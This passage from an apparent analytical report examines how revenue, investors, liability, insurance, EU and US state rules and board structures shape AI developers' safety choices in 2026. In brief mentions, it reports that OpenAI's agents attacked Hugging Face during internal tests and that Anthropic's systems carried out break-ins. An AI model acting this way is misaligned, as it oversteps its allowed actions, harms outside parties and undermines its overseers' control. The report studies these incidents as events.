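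OpenAI's sales depend heavily on good new models. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September and stalled when GPT-6.2 disappointed users, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly, recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. OpenAI's caution in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September may have reduced its revenue, but nobody has shown that the shelved model would have sold better.

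Developers also have to pay for their chips whether or not a new model is ready. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Under its agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a direct competitor, it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, and argues that developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending.

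However, a six-week delay would not bankrupt either leading company. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the next year's commitments almost twice, and then raised $81 billion from its share sale. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion. OpenAI is in the weaker position because it loses far more money on less revenue. If AI companies behave like the airlines Rose studied, whose accident rates increased after unprofitable years, OpenAI's disappointing autumn is a reason to watch its safety work more closely.

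Some rewards for speed are not financial. OpenAI's researchers had a model try to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved one, and they called each other excitedly when they thought the model had succeeded. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that people inside the company saw this as a victory in a commercial race.

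### Investors, founders and staff

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might therefore pay less for the shares.

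Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 in its initial public offering, but sold about 980 million at $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares gained 17 percent on their first day, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows. The shares later fell below $83, but in December, after Anthropic had announced that it would delay training its next model, they stood 45 percent above the offer price. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. However, many other things moved the price, and the offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, when people had talked of $2 trillion in early October.

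OpenAI postponed its share sale. Sam Altman said in September that it would not happen in 2026, because the company had a lot of safety work to do and could do it better while private (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Sceptics suspected financial reasons. The weak sales that followed make their suspicion more plausible, but Altman spoke during a quarter of very fast growth, when selling shares would have been relatively easy.

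The people who decide how fast to go also have their own money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds more than 240 million shares, including certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, each stake is worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away, which weakens their personal motive but doesn't remove it. They generally have to wait up to a year before selling, so a disaster in that time would cost them a great deal. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day.

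When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Many were loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, so the money was only one possible motive, but it gave them a strong reason to resist a board that disrupted the business. Some staff at AI companies say the money doesn't matter much to them. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Such statements are easy to make, though, and are weaker evidence than what OpenAI's staff did.

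### Did anyone lose customers?

OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 70 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026) reports that Brockman credited business customers, whose spending had doubled. The attack did not drive customers away in large numbers, though sales might have grown faster without it.

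Businesses had an understandable reason to stay with OpenAI. The agents did their damage during the company's internal tests, so a bank that used ChatGPT to summarise documents was no worse off than before. Dafoe expected the market not to reward this kind of safety, where a failure leaves customers unharmed.

Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, which began shortly before it disclosed its own break-ins. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models, problems with how long Anthropic kept data from users of its Fable model, and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, customers were reacting mainly to the products rather than the break-ins.

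Anthropic's total sales did not visibly suffer after it refused the Pentagon's terms. The published figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.5 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. But demand for AI coding tools was growing so quickly that it could easily have hidden the loss of some government work. The totals also don't show whether the refusal won Anthropic any customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

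A developer's reputation also depends on its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious accident with anyone's frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore bears only part of the damage its own accidents do to the industry's reputation, and suffers from other companies' accidents no matter how careful it is. A similar shared risk led American nuclear companies to inspect one another after Three Mile Island.

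Recruitment may be a stronger incentive to take safety seriously than sales. Leike left OpenAI complaining about its priorities and joined a competitor within weeks, and a developer cannot easily replace researchers like him. But several of the researchers who resigned in 2026 objected to the whole industry, and a company cannot win them back just by being more careful than its rivals.

### Damage larger than the company

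Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, which should give it a reason to prevent that harm. The reason weakens when the damage could exceed what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can lose no more than $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. It would save money by refusing a $5 billion safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth $20 billion to society.

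A richer company has more to lose in a lawsuit, but even then liability does little to prevent the worst disasters, because afterwards there might be no functioning court or nobody left to sue.

Near misses create another gap. The break-ins of 2026 caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, so their victims may have little to claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe left them unable to. Judges would have to estimate how close each accident came to disaster, which even specialists would find difficult.

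A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other AI developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The American law that has largely protected websites from claims over what their users post may not protect AI companies, whose models help create the content. Juries may also be unsympathetic, since 59 percent of Americans have little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly, according to the National Law Review's *Rogue AI*. *Rogue AI* advises companies to write their safety documents as if lawyers will show them in court. This gives companies a reason to take the documents seriously, but also to avoid recording awkward warnings.

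### Insurance that does not exist

An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes how some insurers test AI systems in simulations before covering them, in effect auditing them. Insurance could therefore give companies some of the incentive to be careful that liability cannot, if the cover were large enough.

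The insurance available to the biggest AI companies is far too small. Specialist insurers think these companies could face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million. The head of one AI insurer said developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

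Insurers have little experience to base prices on. They also fear that one fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

Insurance terms changed in 2026, but only partly because of the summer's accidents. In January, months before the attack on Hugging Face, the organisation that drafts standard American policies released wording that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Some cyber insurers moved the other way and explicitly included AI, often with low limits. After the accidents, insurers including QBE and Beazley reviewed how their cyber policies apply to AI agents. None of this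 shows that careful developers now pay less than careless ones, a difference that would give developers a reason to improve. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policies that would help a proper market develop.

### What a European fine is worth in days

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

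For a company with steady sales, 3 percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue (0.03 × 365). If it considered nothing else, the company would risk the fine to avoid a delay that cost it more than 11 days of sales. The fine is even smaller relative to current revenue when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's sales grew thirteenfold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. After such growth, 3 percent of the previous year's turnover is less than one day of current revenue. If the Commission took another year to decide, the fine would be larger because the Commission would base it on the higher turnover.

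Besides fining a company, the Commission can order it to reduce a danger, restrict sales of a model or withdraw the model from the market. Customers may also leave. The table uses invented numbers for a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU.

| Consequence | Cost in days of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 11 |
| Six months without sales in the EU | 37 |
| Loss of 5 percent of customers for a year | 18 |
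| All three | 66 |
| All three, if the chance of detection is one in four | 16 |

Losing access to the market costs more than three times as much as the fine. But the chance of detection matters just as much. The company should accept a delay costing up to 66 days of revenue if it is sure the Commission will find out, but only 16 days if it thinks the chance of that is one in four. Anthropic was slow to notice its own break-ins and Google was slow to disclose its own, so a regulator could easily miss such events too. Better monitoring and protection for whistleblowers could therefore match the deterrent effect of much larger fines.

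The Act lets developers go as fast as they like if they manage the risks. It also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the worst accidents of 2026 happened during tests.

### American state laws

State penalties are tiny in comparison. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident can owe up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

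These laws mainly penalise companies for hiding things. A developer that breaks its framework risks a public case brought by the state's attorney general, which might worry investors far more than the penalty. But the developer writes the framework itself, and California's law doesn't require it to be ambitious, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Critics fear that companies will do this. Calvin, for example, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal purposes.

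Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to hide that it has neglected a safeguard it claims to have. But checking whether a developer follows its own rules does not show whether those rules are strict enough, and an audit after a release cannot undo harm the model has already caused.

### Who could stop a launch

Some developers have given people outside management power over the company, partly to resist commercial pressure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The Trust can remove those directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee,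 made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

This protects Anthropic's managers well from impatient investors but gives less protection against the managers' own mistakes. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, not for AI safety.

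OpenAI's structure gives a non-profit more direct control. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But the foundation owned about a quarter of the company after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so its wealth rises with OpenAI's value. That money pays for charitable work, which gives even conscientious directors a reason to want the company to grow. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, holds a special share that carries no right to profits.

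There is no public record of either body stopping a release that managers wanted. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed its next model, published accounts credited OpenAI's researchers and Amodei. If managers hold back doubtful models because they expect the directors to object, an effective committee would rarely have to use its power. But outsiders would see the same thing if the committee never objected to anything.

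Two older cases show how formal power can fail. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to review important releases for safety. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for that review. It first denied this, then admitted it in 2024. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman and did so, but he was reinstated within a week.

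On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei announced a delay 11 days after his promise. This went further than Mowshowitz's reading suggested, but it depended on Amodei rather than on any outside body.

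### Why companies ask for rules

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for laws that would restrict their own companies. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that their motives may not be purely public-spirited, since common rules reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety to keep up.

Critics reply that regulation protects established companies from new ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The economic argument behind the charge is sound. If safety tests cost $25 million a year, as Scott Alexander estimated, they would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's. California reduces this problem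 by applying its main requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

Companies can have both motives at once, so it is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would hurt. Mills reports that leading developers fear losing customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. A rule that made such models hard to release would help the leaders commercially, whatever its effect on safety. By contrast, Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one would slow Anthropic itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The waiting period would have almost no effect on a start-up with no frontier model.
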